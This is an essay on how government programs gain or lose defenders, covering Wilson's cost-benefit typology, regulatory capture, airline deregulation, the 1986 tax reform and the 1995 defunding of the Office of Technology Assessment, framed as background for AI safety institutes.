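# Clientele support and policy feedback: how government programs gain defenders, and what this means for AI safety institutes

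## How a program gains and loses defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing government policy on later politics. When a program pays out money, provides a service or protects a market, the people, firms and professions that benefit gain a reason to keep it. If they organise, they can lobby for the program and become its clientele. Some programs survive because of a clientele that formed or organised only after the law passed. Others never gain one, and some anger enough people that legislators repeal them. Researchers developed these ideas by studying pensions, health insurance and business regulation. The same questions about gaining and losing support arise for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities.

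A government program can still end after the law creating it passes. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that when US agencies close, other parts of the bureaucracy take over their programs, and for years his colleagues treated program death as too rare to study. Patashnik and Zelizer gather the evidence against that view in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). They cite a count by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who put the chance that a US spending program ends at one percent a year for its first ten years, with a slow decline afterwards. At that rate, about one program in ten ends within a decade. The risk is higher when the Congress that inherits a program has a different partisan makeup from the one that created it.

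A program can also lose its funding or its purpose without being formally terminated, which is harder to see. In the US, Congress passes one law to establish a program (the authorization) and a separate, usually annual, law to fund it (the appropriation). A legislator who dislikes a program can leave the authorization alone and use the appropriation to deny the program money. Congress can also pass a later law that makes the authorization pointless.

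President Lyndon Johnson acted as though the fight over Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, would go on after Congress passed it in 1965. He called the leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House for what they took to be an event about the Vietnam War. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson made the association's senior officer answer on the spot, and the officer promised to obey the law. Johnson was counting on older people to mobilise to protect their new benefits and on the public to turn on any doctor who refused to treat them, and he was right. Medicare was running within a year and became very popular, though it did not lead to the wider public coverage some of its sponsors had wanted.

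### Who gains and who pays

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the best-known account of why some policies find defenders and others do not in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a volume on nine US regulatory programs. His grid sorts policies by whether their benefits, and separately their costs, are concentrated in a few identifiable groups or spread across the population. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of the book, reports another scholar's judgment that this was Wilson's most distinctive contribution to the theory of regulation.

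| | Costs spread over many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: a public pension that most workers pay for and most expect to draw | Entrepreneurial politics: clean-air limits on factories and power plants |
| **Benefits fall on a few** | Client politics: dredging one town's harbor at the national taxpayer's expense | Interest-group politics: a freight-rate rule that sets railroads against shippers |

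In client politics the winners know they benefit and the losers hardly notice, so the policy tends to pass quietly and last. Entrepreneurial politics has the opposite pattern. Melnick, a political scientist writing on environmental law, treats clean air as a classic case because each person who breathes gains a little, while the costs fall on a relatively small number of companies. Such a policy usually needs an entrepreneur, often a politician or a campaigner, to organise people who would not have organised themselves. In interest-group politics both winners and losers are organised, and the result depends on how they bargain. In majoritarian politics no group has a special stake, and the outcome follows broad public opinion.

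Wilson's grid classifies changes in policy, though people tend to apply it to whole subjects. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) called his approach "marginalist" because it classifies a change by whether that change concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. For example, opening a tax loophole for one industry is client politics, but closing it is entrepreneurial politics, which is where a Stanford teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, places it. A reformer's attempt to close a loophole is therefore much less likely to succeed than the lobbying that opened it.

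Critics have found real problems with the grid. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by Charles Cameron of Princeton, keeps Wilson's four names but drops his axes. Cameron argues that politics itself decides who benefits and who bears the costs, so the distribution cannot be an independent cause. The chapter instead sorts policies by whether their supporters and opponents have organised. The legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens in the common situation where nobody yet knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Paul Pierson, one of the founders of research on policy feedback, objected in 1993 that a single policy has many politically relevant features, and that parties and institutions also shape the result. The grid works best as a first guess about who will support or oppose a program, and it is least reliable for a new program whose costs nobody can estimate.

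### Why small groups organise

Programs in the client cell are politically secure because each beneficiary gains far more than each taxpayer pays. Suppose a program costs $10 million a year, paid equally by 150 million taxpayers and split equally among five firms. Each taxpayer pays about seven cents, and each firm receives $2 million. A firm that pays a lobbyist $100,000 breaks even if the lobbyist raises the program's chance of surviving the year by five percentage points, since five percent of $2 million is $100,000. A taxpayer who mails a letter opposing the program spends more on the stamp than the seven cents at stake that year, even if the letter is certain to work.

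The number of recipients matters as much as the sum. Each of the five firms would like to free ride by letting the other four pay the lobbyist, but any one of them has enough at stake to pay the whole bill. If the same $10 million were divided among 10,000 recipients, each would get $1,000, and the same lobbyist would be worth only $50 to each. To hire the lobbyist, somebody would have to collect dues from thousands of people who would benefit whether or not they paid. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of groups on this problem in 1965.

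Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), added that voters need information to act against a policy. They must learn that it exists, what it costs and which candidates support it, and a loss of seven cents is too small to justify that effort. Politicians know this. Stigler pointed out that a representative cannot stay in office on the combined votes of people who mildly dislike oil import quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, while each industry concerned will work hard to elect a more obliging successor.

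In American farming, the clientele for government payments shrank while each member's stake grew. Between 1950 and 1970, the number of farms fell from about 5.6 million to fewer than three million, while government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion, according to figures in Wilson's earlier essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975). The average payment per farm therefore rose from about $50 to more than $1,000, far more than prices rose over the same period.

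What the arithmetic does not explain is why some very large groups, such as retired people, also organise and win.

### How a policy changes later politics

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". In the early 1990s Pierson and Theda Skocpol described how this happens. In the grid, the groups are a given, but in Pierson and Skocpol's account the policy may create them through the resources it hands out, the lessons people draw from it, the plans they build on it and the officials it puts in place.

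The plainest way a program gains defenders is by giving people resources. After the Civil War the US government paid pensions to permanently injured Union veterans and to the widows of the dead. In Wilson's account, the Grand Army of the Republic, the leading veterans' organisation, then pressed for more generous laws. In 1879 Congress made the pensions retroactive to the date of discharge. In 1890 it dropped the requirement of a war injury, so any permanent disability qualified unless it came from the veteran's "own vicious habits". By 1891 the Commissioner of Pensions called the office the largest executive bureau in the world. The more Congress paid, the more reason veterans had to join the Grand Army, and a larger Grand Army could lobby harder. Thousands of private attorneys who lived off pension claims also helped the program grow. Wilson concluded that "a benefit once bestowed cannot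 easily be withdrawn."

A program's clientele may want something other than money. The US Department of Agriculture, founded in 1862, began by gathering statistics and doing research for farmers. The private society that lobbied for the department had enrolled key congressmen and made every president from Fillmore to Lincoln an honorary member.

Research on Social Security, the US public pension, finds the same process among individual voters. Andrea Campbell showed that the program helped turn older Americans into the country's most politically active age group by giving them a steady income and the free time of retirement. The program also eased the free-rider problem, in which people benefit from lobbying without contributing to it. Because eligibility depends on age, parties and lobby groups know whom to approach. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, attracted members by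 selling them insurance for costs that Medicare doesn't cover, which gave people a reason to join even if they didn't care about its lobbying.

People also draw lessons about government from the way a program treats them. Suzanne Mettler found that veterans who went to college on the G.I. Bill, the 1944 law that paid for their education, felt obliged to give something back and took a larger part in civic life. Joe Soss found that recipients of cash welfare, whose caseworkers had wide and often arbitrary control over their benefits, concluded that government did not listen to people like them and took less part in politics. People draw such lessons only if they notice that government is behind the benefit. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, let people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance. This provision was popular and widely used, but it did not raise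 voter turnout among young people, perhaps because the insurance was private and their parents paid for it.

Investments made in reliance on a policy protect it more slowly. Workers plan their retirement around a pension, and firms buy equipment and train staff to meet a standard. Pierson called the result "lock-in", in which a once-possible alternative becomes hard to adopt because so many people would have to rearrange their affairs. Even firms that disliked a rule may stop fighting it after they have paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on workplace cotton dust once they had complied. He attributed this to the cost of compliance, which now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support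 could also explain the firms' silence. They are right that the silence proves little about motive, but it still mattered for the standard's survival because these firms were its most capable potential opponents.

The last mechanism is administrative capacity, which can sustain a program before it has much of a clientele. Social Security's officials defended the program against cutbacks during the Second World War, when few people were yet drawing benefits, and later lobbied for its expansion and for Medicare. An agency without that capacity is vulnerable even when it has outside support. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development tried to reduce residential segregation around 1970 with support from the courts and advocacy groups, but failed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had more autonomy, made progress against hiring discrimination over the same period.

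American institutions magnify these effects. A major change to a program amounts to a new law, as Wilson observed, and must clear every hurdle the original law cleared, but now the agency and its clients can oppose it at one of them. A single interest can be enough to preserve a program, even if a coalition that spoke for the common good created it.

The research on how often policy feedback occurs is weaker than its confident tone suggests. Campbell herself complained that scholars had picked cases where feedback appeared and then explained why. Better-designed studies have found more modest effects. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that the expansion raised turnout in that year's presidential election by seven percent, and that the effect soon faded.

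### When feedback is weak, and when it turns

Patashnik and Zelizer argue that a policy's power to remake politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested", and much of their article lists ways that policies fail to do so. One common way is spreading the money too thin. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate aid on a dozen distressed cities. To win enough votes in Congress, its sponsors widened eligibility until it covered 227 congressional districts, without increasing total funding. As a result, no place received enough money to have a strong reason to defend the program, and within a few years the government folded it into another funding stream.

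Delaying benefits does similar damage, and it meant that Social Security's popularity was not inevitable. Under the original law, the government began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. In the meantime, an older system of means-tested assistance was paying people immediately and gaining their support. Congress improved Social Security's design in 1939, when it moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, and did so again in 1950.

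Reforms that take a privilege from an organised group for the good of everyone else are the hardest to sustain. Public enthusiasm peaks when the law passes and then fades, while the losers are just starting to prepare their next challenge. Such reforms can still last. Patashnik contrasts airline deregulation, which did, with the 1986 tax reform, which did not. A reform is more likely to last if the law abolishes the institutions through which opponents used to get their way, and less likely if it passes narrowly on a party-line vote. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that the more votes a bill attracts against it, the more likely later Congresses are to amend it, and a party that is angry about losing has a reason to keep fighting the law. If a program was created in a crisis, opponents can later argue that it is no longer needed. The Civilian Conservation Corps put unemployed young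 men to work from 1933 on temporary funding and administrative arrangements, and when the war absorbed the unemployed, politicians saw no more need for it.

In all these cases support was missing, but a policy can also create its own opponents. Grace Skogstad traced this in the European Union's support for biofuels, which began with a broad coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition changed sides, and the EU reduced its support without abolishing it. The policy had defenders and opponents at the same time, and the balance between them shifted. Partial success can also weaken support for a larger program. Campbell has argued that "half solutions" such as Medicare and Medicaid did this to the movement for universal coverage by relieving pressure on the American health system.

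Backlash is organised resistance to a policy change by people whom the change has provoked. In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that it requires people who believe they stand to lose something substantial, the resources to keep a fight going, and a political system that gives them somewhere to fight. SoRelle (2025), in a review of the book, notes that the American system offers many such places, since a group that fails with one set of policymakers can try another.

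The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 shows how quickly a program can lose support, and how little the facts may matter. The act gave older people prescription drug coverage and charged the better-off among them an additional premium, up to $800 for the richest. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay $800. Support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the act about a year after passing it, both times by a wide margin. These were the same organised older voters who had made Medicare so secure, so a group that defends one program will not necessarily defend the next one meant to serve it.

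Patashnik also counted episodes of backlash in *The New York Times* from 1960 to 2019 and found an increase since the 1970s, which he attributes partly to the growing distance between the parties. The count depends on what editors chose to print, so the trend deserves some caution. SoRelle has reservations about the definition of backlash. If it includes patients who complain about insurance costs, it also includes much ordinary interest-group politics, so she suggests keeping the word for people who feel a loss of status. That definition would be sharper. The broad one does little harm when the question is only whether a program survives, because a budget cut has the same effect whether its sponsors felt they had lost money or status.

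### Capture

Defenders can help a program, but they can also end up running it, which is the oldest worry about business regulation.

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave that worry its most influential form. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the usual view in 1971 was that governments regulate industries to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. In exchange for favorable regulation, industries give political parties the votes and resources they need. An industry may get a subsidy, but it usually prefers controls on the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, or official price-fixing. New firms would enter the industry to share a cash subsidy, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms.

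One of Stigler's tests used the limits that US states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short journeys, so he expected strict limits where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads could bear the load. The limits followed this pattern, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

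The test is clever, but a state that cared about the public would also consider one of its three factors, the quality of the roads. In their assessment of the article, Carrigan and Coglianese argue more generally that Stigler's evidence did not rule out the public-interest explanation he was attacking, and that his phrase "as a rule" exaggerated the power of business. They also note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which later became its label.

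"Regulatory capture" has come to mean almost any closeness between an agency and an industry. Here, following Carpenter and Moss, it means that a regulated industry has acted to steer an agency away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. An industry that benefits from a regulation by accident, or because the regulation is good for everyone, has not captured the agency. Proving capture in a given case is a separate and harder matter. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. Under weak capture, which they suspect is widespread, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without any.

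Capture can weaken rules as well as add ones that keep rivals out. An essay in ProMarket (2021) describes a "corrosive" form, in which a legislature or agency intends a rule to be protective but a captured agency waters it down when applying it. This is the more obvious danger for an agency whose job is to find fault with an industry's products.

Capture and client politics are different, though writers often conflate them. A post on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2010), for instance, gives "client politics" as another term for capture. Client politics describes who gains from a policy and who bears the burden, while capture describes what an industry does to an agency that was supposed to serve somebody else. The Pension Office, which served veterans because Congress had told it to, was a pure case of client politics without capture.

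Wilson thought capture theory described some agencies but failed as a general account. In a line that DeLong quotes, he wrote that a single explanation of regulatory politics is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally ...". According to Contemporary Thinkers' entry on *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students out in the late 1970s to study agencies at work, partly to test the theory. In his grid, an industry can be expected to dominate its agency where benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse. But clean-air laws impose heavy costs on organised companies for the sake of everyone else, and it is hard to explain why such laws exist if industries acquire their own regulation.

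Wilson had already challenged the textbook example, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. Critics had come to argue that the railroads obtained the commission to protect themselves from price wars. Wilson answered that some railroads wanted regulation and others feared it, that shippers were also divided, and that the final law banned the price-fixing pools that the railroads had tried to form. The critics' favourite evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking the law's repeal. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter records the prediction of one man with a stake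 in the matter and does not show that the commission did what he expected. But it shows that a regulated industry had a reason to keep its regulator because the regulator was weak.

The studies in Wilson's volume repeatedly point to the professions as an influence on agencies besides industry pressure. Lawyers, economists and engineers bring their own standards into an agency, and many of them care more about their standing among colleagues elsewhere than about the agency itself. Fear of scandal matters too. An official at the Food and Drug Administration dreads approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, far more than delaying a drug that might have saved lives. Wilson admitted to choosing the agencies "by no particular plan", so the volume's counterexamples can refute the claim that industry captures every agency but cannot show how common capture is.

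### Three kinds of defender, and what they defend

An agency may therefore draw support from quite different groups. Beneficiaries, such as pensioners or the users of a government service, want the benefit to continue and have little reason to care which office provides it. Regulated firms may defend an agency because they have already paid to comply with its rules, it keeps rivals out, it reassures their customers, or, like Olney's railroads, they prefer a mild regulator to an angry legislature. Professional communities, made up of scientists, engineers and others who share the staff's training and rely on the agency's work, usually have less money and fewer members, but they are best placed to notice when the quality of that work falls.

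Defenders may save only part of a program. Durability here means the survival of a program's function, funding and independence, and a program can lose one of these while keeping another. The function survives when an agency closes and another office takes over its work, as Kaufman found. If Congress severely cuts a program's funding, the program keeps its statute but can do little. A captured agency can have a secure budget and a full staff but no longer be free to reach conclusions that the industry dislikes. Regulated firms in particular may lobby sincerely for an agency's funding while working against its independence.

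## Airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and rewrote the income tax in 1986. Both laws took privileges away from organised industries to benefit a much larger, unorganised public, which makes them entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's terms. Airline deregulation has lasted nearly half a century, but Congress later reversed much of the tax reform, some of it within five years.

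This contrast is central to Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which studies what happens to reforms after they pass. Patashnik counts a reform as sustained only if its core principles still guide policy when pressure for change arrives. By this standard, a law that stays on the books has failed if legislators fill it with exceptions.

### How the airlines lost their protector

From 1938 to 1978, five presidential appointees on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided where airlines could fly and what they could charge, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation. The American Prospect (1992) explained that the board saw its job as making sure flights connected all the cities with enough demand, and that airlines mostly carried passengers from origin to destination with perhaps a stop or two. This benefited established airlines, because no rival could enter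 their routes or undercut their fares without the board's permission. Stigler thought industries prefer this kind of entry barrier over cash.

Passengers paid higher fares because of regulation. The board controlled only flights between states, so economists could compare those fares with the fares of airlines that flew within one large state. Bailey recalls in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that academics found fares about half as high in states with little regulation. For years this finding had no political effect. As late as 1975, deregulation looked like "an academic idea without a political constituency", Altshuler writes in *The politics of deregulation*.

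The airlines kept their position partly because the public didn't know about it. Senate hearings in 1975 made the cost of regulation visible, and they came during an economic crisis. *Organizing Markets* (Avent-Holt, 2012) argues that this crisis ended decades in which hardly anyone had questioned the board. Those pressing for change included Stephen Breyer, then an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

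The airlines also lost control of the agency. President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted more competition, to run the board, and Kahn loosened its rules in 1977 and 1978. Much of the airlines' protection had depended on how the board chose to use its powers, and a new chairman could use them differently. The industry was also divided, with United, the largest carrier, supporting reform and most of the other airlines opposing it. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977, after eighteen drafting sessions in three months. Opponents had many chances to kill the bill, but they only managed to get it rewritten.

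Scholars still argue over how much credit the economists deserve. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, notes that the origins of deregulation are more disputed than the origins of regulation. But the law's effect on the board matters more to the reform's survival than who persuaded Congress to pass it.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set a timetable for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board's authority over routes ended at the close of 1981, its authority over fares ended a year later, and the board closed at the start of 1985. Its last meeting, in late 1984, ended with "Taps", the bugle call for military funerals, according to Shmoop's *Airline Deregulation*, a study guide. Before the act, an airline that wanted protection from a competitor needed three votes on the five-member board, whereas afterwards it would have had to persuade Congress to create a new agency.

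### Why going back became impractical

Once airlines could choose their own routes, they reorganised around hubs. An airline that flies from one hub to ten other cities connects 55 pairs of cities, ten directly and 45 by a change of planes at the hub. With twenty routes, it connects 210 pairs. Each new route therefore adds more pairs than the last, and the cost of serving each pair falls.

Hubs were expensive to set up. Econlib's *Airline Deregulation* lists larger terminals, information technology and complicated revenue management systems among the fixed costs. Airlines could not easily recover that money if a regulator started assigning routes again. They had also begun changing fares far more often than any five-member board could review. Another Cato Institute article cites an estimate of roughly 80,000 fare changes a day across the industry.

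The companies changed too. Low-cost airlines entered with lower wages, higher productivity and no pension deficits, and they had good reason to fear a return to licensed routes. Eastern Air Lines, the largest American carrier by passengers when deregulation began, failed just over ten years later. The surviving older airlines often struggled to make money, so the industry was not a satisfied clientele for the new policy. But an airline with a strong hub, a low-cost newcomer and an indebted older carrier would each have wanted a different kind of regulation, which made it hard for them to unite behind any one kind.

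Many people still dislike the result. The American Prospect pointed out that a single airline usually comes to dominate each hub. An article in the Washington Monthly argues that the old board gave a city such as Cincinnati roughly the same service as other cities its size, and kept smaller places connected to the national network. *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?* (Mystal, March 2025) blamed the 1978 act for "truly miserable air travel".

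The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation*, another advocate's account, reports that fares have fallen 44.9 percent in real terms since 1978 and cites a 1997 estimate that passengers were saving $19.4 billion a year. Deregulation did not cause the whole fall, because better aircraft were already making flying cheaper. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, reviewed the complaints about dominant airlines, unstable profits and congestion, and still found little reason to second-guess the reform. Whatever its effect on interest groups, a policy that benefits most passengers is easier to keep than one that has failed, even if passengers complain about it.

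### The tax bargain and how it came apart

In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress lowered tax rates and paid for the cut by removing tax expenditures, which are exemptions, deductions and credits through which a government gives up revenue to favor particular activities. The top rate on individual income fell from 50 to 28 percent, and fourteen tax brackets became two. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) lists the tax breaks that Congress removed or limited in exchange. The largest saving, an estimated $25.6 billion, came from repealing the investment tax credit, a subsidy for business investment. New limits on deducting "passive" losses, which many wealthy people had used as tax shelters, saved another $10.9 billion. The act also ended the lower rate on capital gains and the deductions for consumer interest and state sales taxes.

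Hundreds of lobbyists tried to bury the tax reform bill in committee, but it passed by 292 votes to 136 in a Democratic House and 74 to 23 in a Republican Senate, with the support of a Republican president. Fear of blame helped it pass. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group, Treasury Secretary Don Regan, House committee chairman Dan Rostenkowski and Senate committee chairman Bob Packwood each feared being blamed if the bill died on their watch. That fear protected tax reform only while there was a single, famous bill to save. After the bill passed, a legislator could add one small tax break without anyone noticing the damage to the reform.

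The sponsors also left some of the largest tax breaks alone. Rostenkowski kept the deduction for state and local taxes because the bill would have died in his committee without it. The Tax Foundation, another research group, noted that the mortgage interest deduction and the exclusion for employer-paid health insurance survived as well. Homeowners, employers and insurers therefore still had reason to watch the tax committees closely.

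The bargain began to weaken almost at once. In January 1987, three months after President Reagan signed the act, House Speaker Jim Wright suggested postponing some of the individual tax cuts. Wright failed, but a 1990 law raised the top rate to 31 percent. Because that law kept the rate on capital gains at 28 percent, it also brought back the preference for investment income that the 1986 act had abolished. A 1993 law raised the top rate again, to 39.6 percent. Meanwhile, presidents of both parties proposed new or larger tax breaks, including credits for research, low-income housing and child care.

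| | Before the act | After the act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top individual tax rate** | 50% | 28% | 31% under the 1990 law, 39.6% under the 1993 law |
| **Tax expenditures as a share of GDP** | 8.7% | 6% in 1988 | 7.5% in 2002 |

By Mehrotra and Bayer's figures, Congress reversed slightly more than half of the rate cut and a similar share of the cut in tax expenditures. The top rate fell by 22 percentage points, then rose by 11.6 points by 1993. Tax expenditures fell by 2.7 percent of GDP, then rose by 1.5 percent of GDP by 2002. Some of the reform lasted. The top rate has not returned to 50 percent, and Patashnik grants that the act curbed individual tax shelters, although corporate ones multiplied.

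Higher rates also made tax breaks more worth lobbying for. A $1,000 deduction saves a taxpayer $280 at a rate of 28 percent and $396 at 39.6 percent, so it became about 40 percent more valuable to a top-rate taxpayer between 1986 and 1993. If Congress responds by granting more deductions, it loses revenue, which adds to the pressure to raise rates again. The low rates and the limits on tax breaks in the 1986 bargain had supported each other, so raising rates weakened the limits.

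### Patashnik's explanation

In Patashnik's account, a general-interest reform lasts when lawmakers do two things. They must abolish or rearrange the institutions through which the losers used to get favors. They must also get people and firms to invest in the new policy, so that old alliances break up and new interests would lose something if the reform were reversed. The airline reform did both, by closing the Civil Aeronautics Board and by leading the industry to restructure.

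The tax reform did neither. The same few members of the same congressional committees kept the power to grant tax breaks. A reform of procedure might have helped, and Patashnik faults the act for failing to "raise the political transaction costs" of creating loopholes. The act also did not create a group with a stake in the whole trade of fewer tax breaks for lower rates. Millions of taxpayers gained from the lower rates, but each new exemption cost any one of them too little to fight over. In the summer of 1986, before the bill passed, the economist Milton Friedman correctly predicted that "old loopholes will be reintroduced and new ones invented".

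Berry, Burden and Howell, who counted how often programs end, stress whether the coalition that passed a program stays in power. Patashnik instead argues that the most durable reforms break up existing alliances and create new ones, so they can outlast their sponsors. In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik particularly emphasized investments that are hard to reverse, since these can make undoing a policy unattractive even to politicians who never liked it.

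### How well the explanation holds up

Patashnik chose his six cases knowing how they had turned out, so they illustrate the theory but are only a weak test of it. Kelman (2008), who helped design one of the six, the 1990s reform of government purchasing, reviewed the book favorably in *How to sustain reforms*. The airline reform had both of Patashnik's conditions and the tax reform had neither, so comparing them cannot show whether one condition would have been enough. Investment alone may not be enough, since Congress cut back clean-energy tax credits in 2025 even though companies had built factories expecting to receive them.

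Other market reforms provide a little more evidence. In *Creating Competitive Markets*, Landy and Levin (2016) cite the 1996 farm act, which was supposed to end subsidies for major crops. Congress abandoned it after a few years. A market reform is not secure if the old beneficiaries can still get help from the legislature.

A simpler explanation is that Congress can abolish an airline regulator but not the tax code. It has to revisit taxes whenever it needs money, which gives lobbyists a new opportunity each time. Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, observes more generally that economists have had less success when they advise governments to restructure regulation than when they advise eliminating it. Tax law was also unstable well before 1986. Doernberg and McChesney, in *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform*, found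 that tax reforms became more frequent through the 1970s and 1980s. Patashnik could fairly answer that abolition is the most complete way to rearrange an institution. Even so, his advice is less useful for reforms that need a continuing agency or a yearly budget.

The budget deficit is a stronger alternative explanation. It grew from $150 billion in 1987 to $221 billion in 1990, and Mehrotra and Bayer list it with weak public support among the main reasons the act unraveled. Fewer than a third of Americans had expected the act to make the tax system simpler or fairer, and by 1990, 37 percent thought it had made the system less fair. The deficit explains the higher rates better than lobbying does, and tougher rules on loopholes would probably not have stopped a Congress alarmed about debt from raising rates. Patashnik's explanation is stronger for the exemptions, although some of them came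 from presidents pursuing social policy through the tax code rather than from industries seeking favors.

### Policies that last without defenders

Research that did not pick its cases by their outcome poses a harder challenge. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2024) compared state policies that narrowly passed in US referendums with policies that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff gives the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and Washington, which does not, seemingly because of choices voters made almost a century ago.

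The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a dataset of more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900, meaning votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether a measure gets 49.9 or 50.1 percent is nearly a matter of luck, so policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed in popularity, cost and subject. If those that passed are still in force much more often decades later, the vote itself made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

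Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed, many of which had passed at a later attempt. Smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums produced similar results.

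Supporters of a failed measure often try again. Gill and Lang (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study local votes on preserving land. Towns where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns where it barely passed. A second attempt therefore makes up for some narrow defeats, but far from all.

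Freitas-Groff's explanation for this persistence fits poorly with policy feedback. He found no evidence that policies built their own support over time or that voters changed their minds after living with them. The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop paying attention. A referendum draws voters' and politicians' attention to an issue for a while, then their interest moves to other issues and the decision stays in place.

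This rules out the broadest version of the feedback argument, in which a policy survives because it has gained defenders. Most policies seem to survive because few people are trying to remove them, so a researcher who finds a loyal clientele around an old program may be crediting the clientele with a survival that is due to inertia. As Patashnik noted in the Grossmann interview, Berry, Burden and Howell found outright termination rare, but they put the yearly chance that a young program is either altered or ended at four to five percent. That adds up to more than a third of programs over a decade. Programs are much more often altered, as the tax reform was, than repealed.

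The referendum study still leaves room for a narrower argument, that defenders matter most for policies whose opponents have a lasting reason to try again. An average across 800 policies can hide some that gained strong defenders and others that provoked opponents. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less where interest in them was likely to stay high. Legislators can compromise on the size of a tax, and defeated tax proposals often passed later in a weaker form. The 1986 act had both problems, because companies that want tax breaks stay interested in the tax code and Congress can always change a rate by a few points.

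The study also measured whether a policy was in force, not how much money or independence its agency had. The inattention that keeps an old ballot measure in force could leave a program that depends on annual appropriations without funds, because someone in Congress has to remember the program every year.

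## Two research agencies attacked in 1995

In 1995 the US Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its own research agency that advised legislators on science and technology, and so closed it. Congress came close to doing the same to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), a part of the health department that studied which medical treatments work. Both agencies published expert findings for other people to use and had no power to give orders, which makes them closer precedents for a government body that tests AI models than an airline regulator is.

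### Congress's technical advisers

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by executive agencies, which employed the experts who testified in favor of new technical programs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over the next two decades. By early 1995, according to the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995), OTA had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million. That was about one percent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies.

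OTA's designers took care to keep it neutral. Its work was overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Ordinary members of Congress could not commission a study. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA made policy recommendations only in its first assessment. After that it set out options and their likely consequences.

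This neutrality did not prevent every quarrel. In a 1984 paper, OTA doubted that President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles would work. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. In its own paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of political bias but praised the office's quality controls. The office's reputation recovered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 1988 Associated Press headline that called OTA a "nonpartisan player".

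### The votes to close it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own budget. The House bill for that budget gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) no money. Ron Packard, who managed the bill, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies duplicated its work.

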